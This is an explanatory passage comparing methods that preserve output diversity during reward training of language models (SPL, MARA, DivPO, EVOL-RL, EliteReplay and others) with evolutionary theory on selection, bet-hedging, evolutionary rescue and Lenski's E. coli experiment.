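Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. A larger α evens out the probabilities of complete answers without changing their order. Raising the sampling temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible tokens at each step, so odd choices accumulate over a long answer. In one of the paper's examples, a DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor and ended it in fragments of computer code.

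GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead, in a method called *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA). In each batch of sampled answers, they first choose a threshold for a good answer. The good answer with the highest probability under the base model becomes the anchor. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

r(anchor) + β·log( π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(y) )

Rarer good answers therefore get a higher reward, set so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

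A third remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the batch. Sinha and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, each outcome's probability then converges to a value proportional to its reward.

The corridor robot's three routes, which score 1, 0.8 and 0.5, show how differently these remedies spend reward on variety:

| Objective | A | B | C | Average reward |
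|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 93.6% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| SPL, β = 0.1, α = 0.2 | 77.3% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.95 |
| MARA, β = 0.1, threshold 0.8 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| IPS, no penalty | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% | 0.82 |

SPL triples the share of route B but makes the poor route C about 25 times as common. MARA keeps C rare, but it treats B as equal to A and so loses nearly all the reward gained in training. IPS does worse than the untrained policy, because a route that earns half the reward gets half the probability. These drawbacks come from graded scores, such as those of a reward model. If A and B both scored 1 and C scored 0, as in RLVR, MARA would lose almost no reward and IPS would drop C altogether.

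### Tests of SPL and MARA

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations. It also offered a better trade-off than more careful ways of sampling from the DPO model in six of the nine. Quality still fell when α was large.

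Their test on math problems measured accuracy on one attempt and on many. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and the more random models did worse on a first attempt. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL's accuracy with 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's, but only 4% higher than that of DPO with a raised temperature. More than half the gain was therefore available without retraining. These problems were harder but not of a new kind, so the result suggests that variety helps with repeated attempts but provides little evidence about whether it helps in a new domain.

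GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on the earlier task of outputting either 1 or 2, where ordinary training had nearly always settled on one answer. Many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often, with almost no loss of reward. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, tested it on a different set of prompts, and scored its answers with a different reward model. In the table, RLOO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they added MARA to, and the last column shows how many functionally different answers the model gave.

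| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Embedding diversity | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

This is close to the right test, since MARA and RLOO earned nearly the same training reward. On the test prompts, the forward-KL version of MARA leads by about two standard errors and the reverse-KL version by about one. But MARA's embedding diversity was no higher than RLOO's, so the lead is hard to attribute to variety. The test also changed both the prompts and the judge, so MARA may have done better only because it learned fewer of the first reward model's quirks.

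In a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 with the same number of evaluations. The number of structurally separate groups among them did not rise (67 without MARA and 59 with it, and an uncertainty of about 8).

### Choosing rare good answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave DPO's objective alone and change which pairs it learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds a training pair for each prompt in four steps:

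1. Sample many responses from the model.
2. Score each one with a reward model.
3. Put those near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how wide each group is.
4. Train the model to prefer the rarest response in the top group to the most common response in the bottom group.

A response can count as rare because the model gives it low probability, because it uses unusual words, or because another language model classifies it as rare. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO, with the best response as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one.

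In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. It named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Across 10,000 attempts, the average share of unique entries was 24% before training, 9% after DPO on freshly sampled pairs and 54% after DivPO. Nearly all outputs were in the required format after either kind of training, compared with 46% before, and a separate reward model scored the outputs of the two trained models about equally. In this task, DivPO increased variety with almost no loss of quality compared with DPO, presumably because one invented name is as good as another.

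DivPO's added variety came with a larger loss of quality in the story tasks. When the model listed five keywords for a given title, DivPO at ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, with a quality score 6.4% lower. The researchers then had the original Llama model write full stories from the keywords. Stories from DPO's keywords had a quality score of 0.164 and 708 unique words, while those from the original model's keywords had 0.161 and 766. With DivPO's keywords, raising ρ from 10% to 50% lowered the quality score from 0.163 to 0.153 and increased the unique words from 737 to 921. No reported setting beat the original model on both measures.

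In the keyword tests, the same reward model chose the training pairs and graded the results, which may have inflated the scores of both DPO and DivPO. The DivPO results are still good evidence that preference training need not narrow a model so much. But all the tests used the kind of creative request the models had trained on, so they did not measure whether the extra variety helps in new conditions.

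### Majority and novelty

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, tested their models on unfamiliar problems. Their method, EVOL-RL, trains a model on math problems without an answer key. It builds on TTRL, an earlier method that samples many answers, treats the most common one as correct and rewards agreement with it. A model trained with TTRL can get stuck on a wrong answer if that answer is the most common.

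EVOL-RL also lets the majority decide which responses score well, but varies the reward within each group according to novelty. It embeds each response's reasoning and computes novelty as one minus the average of its mean similarity to others in the same group and its similarity to the closest match in the whole batch. Responses that agree with the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and valid responses that disagree earn between −1 and −0.5. More novel responses earn more within each range, but a dissenting response always scores below a majority one. The method also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a response's probability, which helps the model learn from rare successes.

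The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. AIME25 is a harder math competition, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives the percentage correct with one attempt and with 16.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 / 89.6 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 34.4 / 85.6 |
| TTRL | 79.3 / 83.2 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 36.2 / 75.9 |
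| EVOL-RL without novelty | 79.3 / 88.7 | 11.1 / 34.8 | 37.9 / 81.4 |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8 / 93.8 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 38.8 / 89.1 |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of variety, because they differ only in the novelty reward and have almost the same first-attempt scores on the training problems. On AIME25, the version with the novelty reward scores 5 points higher on a first attempt and 7 points higher with 16 attempts. On GPQA, it scores less than a point higher on a first attempt. The 16-attempt scores on GPQA mean little, because each question has four options and random guessing would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

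The AIME25 result is encouraging, but the competition has only 30 problems and the size of the effect depended on the training set. When Zhou and colleagues trained on another competition, AIME24, removing novelty lowered the first-attempt score on AIME25 only from 17.1% to 15.9%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 6.6%. After training on a larger math set, an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on the first attempt with their method than with TTRL on two broad reasoning benchmarks (55.3% against 53.4% on MMLU-Pro) and slightly lower on a third.

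Variety plausibly improves the first attempt by helping during training, since a model can't use a fallback on its first attempt. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one sampled response was right on problems where the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45% to 38% under TTRL and rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. A model that still samples the right answer can learn from it later. The benefit doesn't depend on majority voting, because adding all three of EVOL-RL's changes to ordinary RLVR, which uses an answer key, raised the first-attempt score on AIME25 by 7.1 points.

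### Rehearsing the base model's solutions

In the most complete test, *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) first collects varied solutions from the base model, then trains the model to imitate them during reward training. The task is to turn a question into a query in the database language SQL. To collect the solutions, the method adapts MAP-Elites, the algorithm that built the six-legged robot's map of gaits. Another language model lists possible approaches, the base model tries the ones missing for each question, and an archive keeps at most one correct query of each type. Training then gives 95% of the weight to GRPO and 5% to imitating the archive.

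The researchers compared EliteReplay with GRPO and three other methods meant to preserve variety or raise pass@k. All five started from Qwen3.5-4B-Base and trained for 100 steps on the same questions from the BIRD dataset. On new BIRD questions, they all scored between 52% and 56% with one attempt, up from 25.3% for the base model. The researchers then tested them on Spider, a dataset with different databases. EliteReplay scored 78.6% with one attempt, and the best alternative scored 76.2%. With 128 attempts, the scores were 93.2% and 86.9%. Preserving variety came with a lead of 2.4 percentage points with one attempt and 6.3 points with 128.

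The researchers also checked whether the trained model, in 128 attempts, still produced each type of correct query that the base model had produced in 128 attempts. On BIRD, EliteReplay kept 62% of these types and the other methods kept 34–39%. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the base model itself would miss some of its rarer types if sampled again.

Harm from narrowing showed most clearly on ambiguous questions. "Employees of a department" can mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there, and the benchmark AmbiQT contains questions with two readings. With 128 attempts, the base model wrote correct queries for both readings on 37.0% of questions. After reward training, the figure was 27.0% with EliteReplay, whose deliberate rehearsal recovered only part of the lost ability, and 14.2% with the best alternative.

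A result on math makes the explanation less clear. The models trained only on SQL, yet EliteReplay raised the first-attempt score on MATH-500 from 28.3% to 35.5%, while three of the other methods lowered it. Moussa and colleagues suggest that rehearsal reduces forgetting, which could explain a steady score but not one above the base model's. Varied SQL queries are also unlikely to teach a model new ways of doing math. Imitating correct solutions therefore probably helps in some way unrelated to variety, and it may have helped on Spider too.

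One of the alternatives, from *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), partly controls for this because it also has the model rehearse its own earlier answers but doesn't search for rare ones. The method sets aside training questions that the starting model almost always solves and, on those questions, trains the model only to keep its old answers, using a forward KL penalty. On the other questions, it uses reward with no penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues' criticism of the forward KL doesn't apply to the questions set aside, because it concerns a penalty combined with a reward. *The Choice of Divergence* reports better scores than GRPO with one attempt and with many, and less forgetting on other tasks. In the EliteReplay comparison, however, the method scored below the base model on BIRD with 128 attempts. The base model answered only a quarter of BIRD questions correctly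 on a first attempt, so it may have had few reliable answers to rehearse.

### Variety or steadier training

Reward training sometimes fails abruptly, and any method that prevents the failure will then look good by comparison. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with five RLVR recipes, including two with divergence penalties. Accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies and propose *Mesh Learning*, in which another language model suggests several methods for each problem and a regularizer stops any one method from dominating. Mesh Learning beat the other recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points, and its accuracy did not collapse.

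It is unclear how much of this is due to variety at test time, because Mesh Learning also kept training stable while the baselines broke down, and its suggestions brought in ideas from a second model. Narrowing doesn't always lead to such a breakdown. In the long training run that Chen and colleagues studied, the model lost some of its rarer successes after epoch 5, but its first-attempt accuracy held steady. Stopping at epoch 5 would have kept the extra variety with no loss of first-attempt accuracy, so a fair test of a diversity method needs a baseline that stopped at a sensible time.

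More stable training can also come with worse final performance. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares the forward and reverse KL as ways to keep each update close to the policy that generated the latest samples. The forward KL made training smoother but gave a lower final score. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also finds the reverse KL better for a small model learning math, probably because the forward KL keeps the model more random than is useful.

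### Measuring what survives, including mistakes

Most of these studies count a behavior as lost if it doesn't appear in a limited number of samples. *Escaping Policy Contraction* proposes a more direct measure for RLHF, the *support retention ratio*, which is the share of the SFT model's outputs that still have non-negligible probability after reward training. Researchers can calculate the probability of an SFT output under the new model, so they can detect a behavior that would take a million samples to appear.

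The ratio depends on the cutoff below which a probability counts as negligible. Suppose the robot's 60/30/10 split is the SFT policy and the cutoff is 1%. Training at β = 0.1 keeps routes A and B above the cutoff, so the ratio is 0.9. At β = 0.05, B drops to 0.9% and the ratio falls to 0.6. A cutoff of 0.5% would have kept B and left the ratio at 0.9.

The paper's method, CaPPO, modifies PPO so that each update balances reward, entropy and closeness to the reference model, and it steers the model toward a chosen level of randomness. Across three preference datasets and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, its retention ratio was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than PPO's and its win rate was 2 to 4 points higher. On these tasks, CaPPO therefore kept more of the SFT model's outputs without giving worse answers than PPO. The higher win rate could come from milder training, since PPO can lower quality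 by over-optimizing a flawed reward model.

A high ratio is not always desirable, because it counts bad outputs as well as good ones. If an SFT assistant sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, keeping that advice would raise the ratio, even though developers want it to become as improbable as possible. The strategy count in EliteReplay avoids this problem by including only correct queries, but it needs a program that can recognize a correct answer. DivPO and MARA use a reward threshold instead, so they can promote a rare bad answer that the reward model scores above the threshold. SPL has no such filter. Its extra randomness applies to every answer, so harmful answers stay rare only if their rewards are low enough.

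## What evolutionary theory says about selection, variation and changing environments

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem for about a century. Natural selection makes the types that reproduce best more common, but when conditions change, a population may need a type that it has nearly lost. Selection and an optimally trained policy follow the same basic mathematics, so some of the biologists' results carry over exactly. Other results depend on processes that ordinary reward training lacks, such as mutation, or on a different goal.

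### Selection and the KL penalty

Suppose a population contains several types whose offspring always resemble their parents, and type i grows at a constant rate r_i. After time t, there are n_i(0)·exp(r_i·t) individuals of that type. Dividing by the size of the whole population gives the type's share:

p_i(t) = p_i(0)·exp(r_i·t) / Z(t)

Here Z(t) is the number that makes the shares add up to one. Differentiating gives the *replicator equation*,

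dp_i/dt = p_i·(r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average growth rate in the population. A type's share rises while it grows faster than the average and falls while it grows more slowly.

The formula for the shares is also the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the base policy as the starting population, the rewards as the growth rates and 1/β as t. The corridor robot trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 takes its three routes in the proportions that three competing types would reach after 10 units of time. A weaker penalty corresponds to longer selection, so at β = 0.05 the time is 20 units.

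Training runs with different values of β end at policies that match successive moments in the history of one population, so time in that history does not correspond to time within a training run. The steps within a run follow the replicator equation only under special conditions, such as natural gradient ascent.

Selection narrows a population, but it changes the population no more than is needed to reach a given average growth rate. Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, proves that this holds at every moment when change is measured by KL divergence from the starting composition. For the robot, this means that the optimum at β = 0.1 is closer to the base policy than any other policy with the same average reward of 0.987.

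The formula multiplies each type's starting share, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same limit in its model of RLVR, where training can't amplify correct answers to a problem if the base model never produces any.

### Variation as fuel

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, derives a simple version from the replicator equation. The average growth rate is the sum of p_i·r_i, so it changes at the rate

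dr̄/dt = Σ r_i·p_i·(r_i − r̄) = Var(r)

The average therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates. Once the fastest-growing type has taken over, the variance is zero and selection stops.

In the three-route example, the variance in reward falls from about 0.025 under the base policy to about 0.003 at β = 0.1 and 0.0004 at β = 0.05. The first 10 units of selection (to β = 0.1) raise the average reward by 0.097, and the next 10 (to β = 0.05) raise it by only 0.011. Fisher's theorem explains why most of the gain comes early, when the variance is largest.

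Selection can increase variance before reducing it. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, show that the variance changes at a rate equal to the third cumulant, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. If most types are mediocre and a few are much better, the variance first grows. Suppose the base robot took the best route, A, on 10% of its runs, B on 30% and C on 60%. The variance would rise from 0.032 to about 0.038 at t = 2.5 as A became more common, and then fall. Reward training can therefore make a policy more varied at first when its best behavior starts out rare.

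They also point out that the theorem depends on how one measures fitness. It holds when fitness is a growth rate in continuous time. If fitness is the number of offspring per generation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average.

Real populations also lose variety by chance, which biologists call *genetic drift*. Krug's model has a fixed population of N individuals. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and a randomly chosen one dies. If all N individuals belong to different but equally fit types, a single type is left after roughly N generations, and each type has a 1/N chance of being the survivor. Similarly, when GRPO was applied to the toy problem with three equally good outputs, chance differences in sampling decided which one took over. Drift also removes useful mutations. In a large population,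 a single new mutant with a 1% fitness advantage dies out about 99% of the time, usually while it is still rare.

### What keeps populations varied

Selection and drift alone would make populations uniform. Mutation creates new types, but most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that selection is guaranteed to raise average fitness only when mutation is very rare.

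Ahmed and colleagues simulated the balance between mutation and selection. They started with a million identical individuals of fitness 1 and gave each offspring a 20% chance of a harmful mutation, with rates and effects based on influenza. Over thousands of generations, average fitness settled at 0.80 and the variance at 0.035. This average is exactly what the theory predicts, which is the fitness of the best type multiplied by the 80% chance of escaping a harmful mutation. The population remained varied, but nearly all of the variety consisted of individuals that were less fit than the best type. Similarly, when a policy is random only for the sake of randomness, nearly all of the variety in its behavior is worse than its best behavior.

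Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, creates new combinations of existing variants. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different lineages compete, and one usually drives out the other. With recombination, some offspring can inherit both.

Selection preserves variety when a type does better the rarer it is, which is called *negative frequency-dependent selection*. Ahmed and colleagues give an example in which every individual carries two copies of a gene. Individuals with two copies of variant A leave 1 offspring on average, those with one A and one B leave 1.2, and those with two copies of B leave 0.01. Although having two copies of B is nearly fatal, B settles at 14% of the gene pool. It does well while it is rare because almost every copy is paired with an A, but as it spreads, more copies are paired with another B and do badly.

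Ordinary reward training gives an output the same reward however often the model produces it. Of the methods meant to preserve variety, IPS-GRPO divides an outcome's reward by its frequency, and EVOL-RL gives more reward to answers that differ from the rest of the batch. Both are forms of negative frequency-dependent selection. Fisher's simple guarantee does not cover this case, because each type's fitness changes as the population does. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves a version that still holds, but it concerns how fast the population changes, and the change need not raise average fitness. In the earlier example, the robot trained with IPS had a lower average reward than the untrained one.

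### Variation that selection cannot see

Selection can act on a genetic difference only if the difference has some effect. *Layers of Cryptic Genetic Variation Underlie a Yeast Complex Trait* (Lee, Coradini and colleagues, 2019) defines *cryptic genetic variation* as variation that normally has no effect on an organism's traits and shows up only after a particular genetic or environmental disturbance. For instance, a gene variant that matters in drought may spread by chance over many wet years.

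Some organisms have mechanisms that hide variation. In fruit flies, the protein Hsp90 masks the effects of many mutations. Under stress, the masking fails and flies with a range of unusual body forms appear, as *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes.

Hidden variation can survive even strong selection. In *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013) simulated populations under selection that favored keeping a trait constant. Stronger selection reduced the share of genetic variation that was visible, but it did not deplete the hidden part at any strength they tried. A population can therefore look uniform and still carry hidden variation. This variation may or may not help in new conditions, because selection has not yet acted on its effects there. In some laboratory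 populations, more hidden variation led to faster adaptation, according to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*.

The closest counterpart in a trained policy is a behavior that appears only with certain inputs. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to go right when it sees a cart on the left. While it trains for speed in open corridors, this response never appears, so no reward favors or penalizes it. Training can still change it. The model that played Alice and Bob, for example, lost its correct answers to questions that were absent from its reward training. How well hidden behaviors survive therefore has to be tested in trained models and can't be inferred from biology.

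### Bet-hedging

Populations also benefit from a kind of variety that selection favors. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen (1966) asked what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year. A seed that germinates in a good year produces many more, but in a bad year it may produce none. A seed that stays in the soil produces none that year but will probably survive to the next.

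Consider a simplified version. Type A leaves 2 offspring in a normal year and none in a bad one, type B leaves 1 in either, and one year in ten is bad. If a lineage makes a share b of its offspring type B, it grows by a factor of 2 − b in normal years and b in bad ones. Growth multiplies from year to year, so over a long period the lineage grows by the *geometric mean* of these factors:

growth per year = (2 − b)^0.9 · b^0.1

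| Share of type B | Average over a single year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| 5% | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best share of B is 20%. A lineage of pure A has the highest average growth in any single year, but the first bad year wipes it out. After ten years, the average pure-A lineage has grown 357-fold, compared with 141-fold for the average lineage with 20% B. However, 65% of the pure-A lineages are extinct by then, and the surviving 35% account for the whole average.

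Biologists call a strategy *bet-hedging* if it raises geometric mean fitness but lowers ordinary average fitness, as *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains. A lineage can hedge by diversifying, which means producing a mixture of types, or hedge conservatively by making every individual a safe type. The classic example of bet-hedging is delayed germination in annual plants of the Sonoran Desert, where rainfall varies widely.

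The benefit of hedging in this example depends on A failing completely in bad years and on the whole lineage having its bad years together. If A left even 0.2 offspring in bad years, the best share of B would be zero, and pure A would grow by a factor of about 1.59 a year. If each individual instead faced an independent 10% risk, a large lineage of pure A would grow by a factor of about 1.8 every year, and adding B would slow its growth.

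The two types must also come from the same parents. If A and B were separate strains, each producing only its own type, the first bad year would kill every A and leave only B, which doesn't grow at all. Offspring therefore have to inherit the tendency to produce both. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) models individuals whose type is fixed at birth and whose offspring inherit the strategy for assigning types. A policy that chooses its route at random is like such a strategy.

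The geometric mean is an approximation for large populations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* reports that it does not reliably predict when hedging is beneficial in small populations, where the size of year-to-year fluctuations also matters.

### Why reward training does not hedge

Standard reward training maximizes the ordinary average, which corresponds to the middle column of the table and is highest for pure A. A KL penalty would keep some B in the mixture, but the amount would depend on β and on how common B was in the base policy. The chance of a bad year would affect that amount only through the average rewards.

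*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple betting game to show how maximizing expected wealth can go wrong. An agent stakes its wealth on a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% of the stake per toss, so an agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything. But one win and one loss multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and almost every such agent ends up with close to nothing. Agents trained with PPO did better but still lost money. An agent that always staked a quarter of its wealth would increase it by about 0.6% per toss in the long run.

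Their other example is a weaker case against maximizing averages. A delivery robot can take a short route or a longer, safe one. On the short route, there is a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys it. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, yet a robot that always takes the short route will eventually be destroyed. The problem comes from scoring each trip separately. If the reward covers the robot's whole working life, the safe route has the higher average total for any life of 23 trips or more. Developers could fix this by training on a longer horizon while still maximizing average reward. In the betting game, a longer horizon doesn't help because gains and losses multiply.

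Most rewards for AI systems add up instead of multiplying. If a thousand corridor robots all take route A and carts block it everywhere on one day in ten, they lose a tenth of their deliveries on average, and sending some of them along a less reliable route would lose more. A hospital that needs at least one delivery to arrive every day would still want to hedge by splitting the fleet between routes, because the value of deliveries to the hospital doesn't add up across robots.

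*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of need into the training objective. It assumes that the developer doesn't know the right reward function and has only a probability distribution over several. Training samples a set of answers, draws a reward function at random and scores the set by its best answer. Both the random draw and the best-answer scoring are needed to favor varied answers. With one known reward function, some policy that always gives the same answer is optimal even when only the best answer counts. If there are several reward functions but answers are scored one at a time, the policy just maximizes the average of those functions. When each reward function accepts a different single answer and all are equally likely, the unique best policy under the combined objective spreads its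 probability evenly over those answers, provided that training samples at least two answers per set.

The benefit of random variation can be small. Suppose 90% of users want one answer, 10% want another, and each user sees two independent samples. The best policy gives the popular answer 90% of the time and satisfies 91% of users, compared with 90% for a policy that always gives the popular answer. A system that deliberately shows one of each satisfies everyone. Software can often coordinate its outputs in this way, but biological lineages mostly have to hedge by chance because their members can't coordinate.

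### The race to adapt

Bet-hedging prepares a lineage for recurring changes. After a lasting change, a population may have to evolve or die out. Gomulkiewicz and Holt analyzed this situation, known as *evolutionary rescue*, in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). The population shrinks because its members are adapted to the old conditions, while selection makes later generations better suited to the new ones. If the population adapts soon enough, it recovers, and its size over time follows a U-shaped curve.

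Barfield and Holt, in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, restate the model in two equations. Let N be the size of the population and d the distance between its average trait and the best value in the new environment. Then

N_t = W_(t−1)·N_(t−1) and d_t = k·d_(t−1)

Average fitness W, the number of surviving offspring per adult, is

W_t = W_max·√(w/(w + P))·exp( −d_t² / (2(w + P)) )

where W_max is the fitness of a perfectly adapted individual, w measures how forgiving the environment is and P is the variance of the trait. The factor k equals (w + (1 − h²)·P)/(w + P), where h² is *heritability*, the fraction of the variation that offspring inherit in a way selection can use. Without heritable variation, k is 1 and the population never gets any closer to the new optimum.

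In an invented example, a population of 1,000 has w = 9, P = 1, W_max = 1.5 and an initial distance of 4, so its fitness starts at 0.64. With a heritability of 0.5, the population falls to about 170 after eight generations and then recovers. With a heritability of 0.25, it falls to about 35 after 17 generations before recovering. With no heritability, fewer than one individual is expected after 16 generations. In these equations, a population with any heritable variation eventually recovers, so Gomulkiewicz and Holt set a critical size below which they expected chance events to drive it extinct. If that size were 100, only the population with a heritability of 0.5 would survive.

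Barfield and Holt also ran simulations that included chance. They let 100 populations evolve separately under the same stable conditions, then put each through the same sudden change 100 times. Populations survived in 44% of the runs, but one starting population survived in 98% of its runs and another in only 3%. The amount of genetic variance at the time of the change accounted for 53% of the differences in survival between populations, and their average genetic value for 20%. The populations had the same size limit and faced the same change, so the results are strong theoretical evidence that existing genetic variation affects survival.

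A population can also be rescued by a mutation that arises after the change. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, compare the two sources for adaptation that depends on a single gene. If the population shrinks by a fraction r per generation and the useful mutation arises at rate u, a variant already present at frequency p₀ is the likelier rescuer when

p₀ > u/r

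When a population declines faster, new mutations have less time to arise, so the population depends more on the variants it already has. In one simulated case, where 10,000 individuals decline by a third of a percent per generation and the mutation rate is one in a million, the threshold is just three existing copies of the variant.

A few copies of the variant are unlikely to rescue the population, however. In that case, carriers increase by about 0.7% per generation, and each copy has only about a 1.3% chance of escaping accidental loss. Three copies therefore rescue the population about 4% of the time, and a 50% chance would require about 52 copies. A rare fallback behavior in a policy is similar in one respect, since it helps only if it appears before the attempts run out. If developers can retrain the policy, new rewards can amplify a behavior that still appears occasionally, but the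 policy must first discover one that is absent. How much this matters depends on how quickly failures do damage and how quickly the developers can respond.

### One type that responds to conditions

A population can also cope with change if its individuals adjust to their surroundings. Biologists use the term *phenotypic plasticity* for this ability of the same genes to produce different traits in different conditions. For example, a plant that grows drought-resistant leaves when the soil is dry can replace two specialists, one suited to wet years and the other to dry years.

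Plasticity needs a cue that arrives in time and gives reliable information about coming conditions. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* (Cohen, 1967) extended the seed model to include such cues and found that long-run growth rises with the correlation between the cue and the eventual yield.

In the example with types A and B, the best lineage without a cue hedges and grows by a factor of 1.44 a year. With a perfect forecast, it makes only type A before normal years and only type B before bad ones, and grows by a factor of 1.87. If the forecast is right 90% of the time in both kinds of year, the best lineage grows by a factor of 1.67. It makes only type B after a forecast of a bad year, but still makes about 2.4% of its offspring type B after a forecast of a normal year. A lineage that made only type A after a forecast of a normal year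 would die out the first time a bad year came instead, which happens about once a century.

In *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, Law and Xue (2023) describe the gain from a cue in terms of mutual information, which here is how much the cue reveals about the coming year. For the 90% forecast, that amount is 0.146 in natural-log units, which is exactly how much the forecast adds to the logarithm of yearly growth. They also explain that organisms don't always use cues because sensing and signaling take resources, and because conditions may change again before a trait has finished developing.

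In their own model, a lineage can do without an outside signal if conditions follow a pattern. Bad years come in runs of about five, so a seed that has lain dormant for several years has probably waited out most of a bad run, and its age carries information about the weather. Lineages whose germination rate depended on seed age grew faster than those that hedged at a fixed rate. Growth improved with the number of years a seed could track, up to about the length of a bad run. When each year's weather was independent of the last, age was useless and a fixed rate was best. The corridor robot that remembers which routes have failed has the same kind of advantage over one that picks at random.

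Biological theory therefore agrees with the earlier result from reinforcement learning that a policy needs no randomness if it can see the cart. Most language models are highly plastic in this sense, since a prompt can change what they do without changing their weights.

But plasticity can leave a population less prepared for conditions outside the range it covers. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* notes that if a plastic response reduces the standing variation in a population, it also limits what later selection can work on. *Evolutionary rescue* gives the limits of plasticity as one reason to expect that populations facing severe change will need to evolve to survive in the long term. A robot trained to go right whenever a cart blocks the left doesn't need random detours while carts are the only obstacle. If a flood closes both sides, going right no longer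 works, and any detour it used to take through the next corridor would be more useful than its skill with carts.

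## Evolution experiments and the limits of the comparison

Biologists have tested parts of this theory in the laboratory, checking whether bacteria lose abilities they no longer use and whether varied populations cope better with a sudden change than uniform ones. Both results are relevant to preference training, but a trained model differs from a population in ways that limit the comparison.

### Unused abilities in *E. coli*

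In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from two nearly identical strains. Every day, his group moved a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where glucose was the only food the ancestral bacteria could use. After 20,000 generations, the populations were about 70% fitter on glucose than their ancestors. The ancestors could also grow on many other foods, but the flasks contained none of them.

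A population can lose an unused ability in two ways. A mutation that helps the bacteria grow on glucose may damage their ability to use something else, a trade-off called *antagonistic pleiotropy*. Other mutations may damage the unused ability without affecting growth on glucose. Selection doesn't remove these, so they build up by chance, which is called *mutation accumulation*.

Trade-offs should cause most of their losses early, when helpful mutations spread fastest, and should often remove the same ability from separate populations. Accumulated mutations should cause losses at a steady rate, and the losses should differ between populations. They should also cause far greater losses in *mutator* populations, which have faulty DNA repair and about 100 times the usual mutation rate. Three of the 12 populations became mutators within about 8,500 generations.

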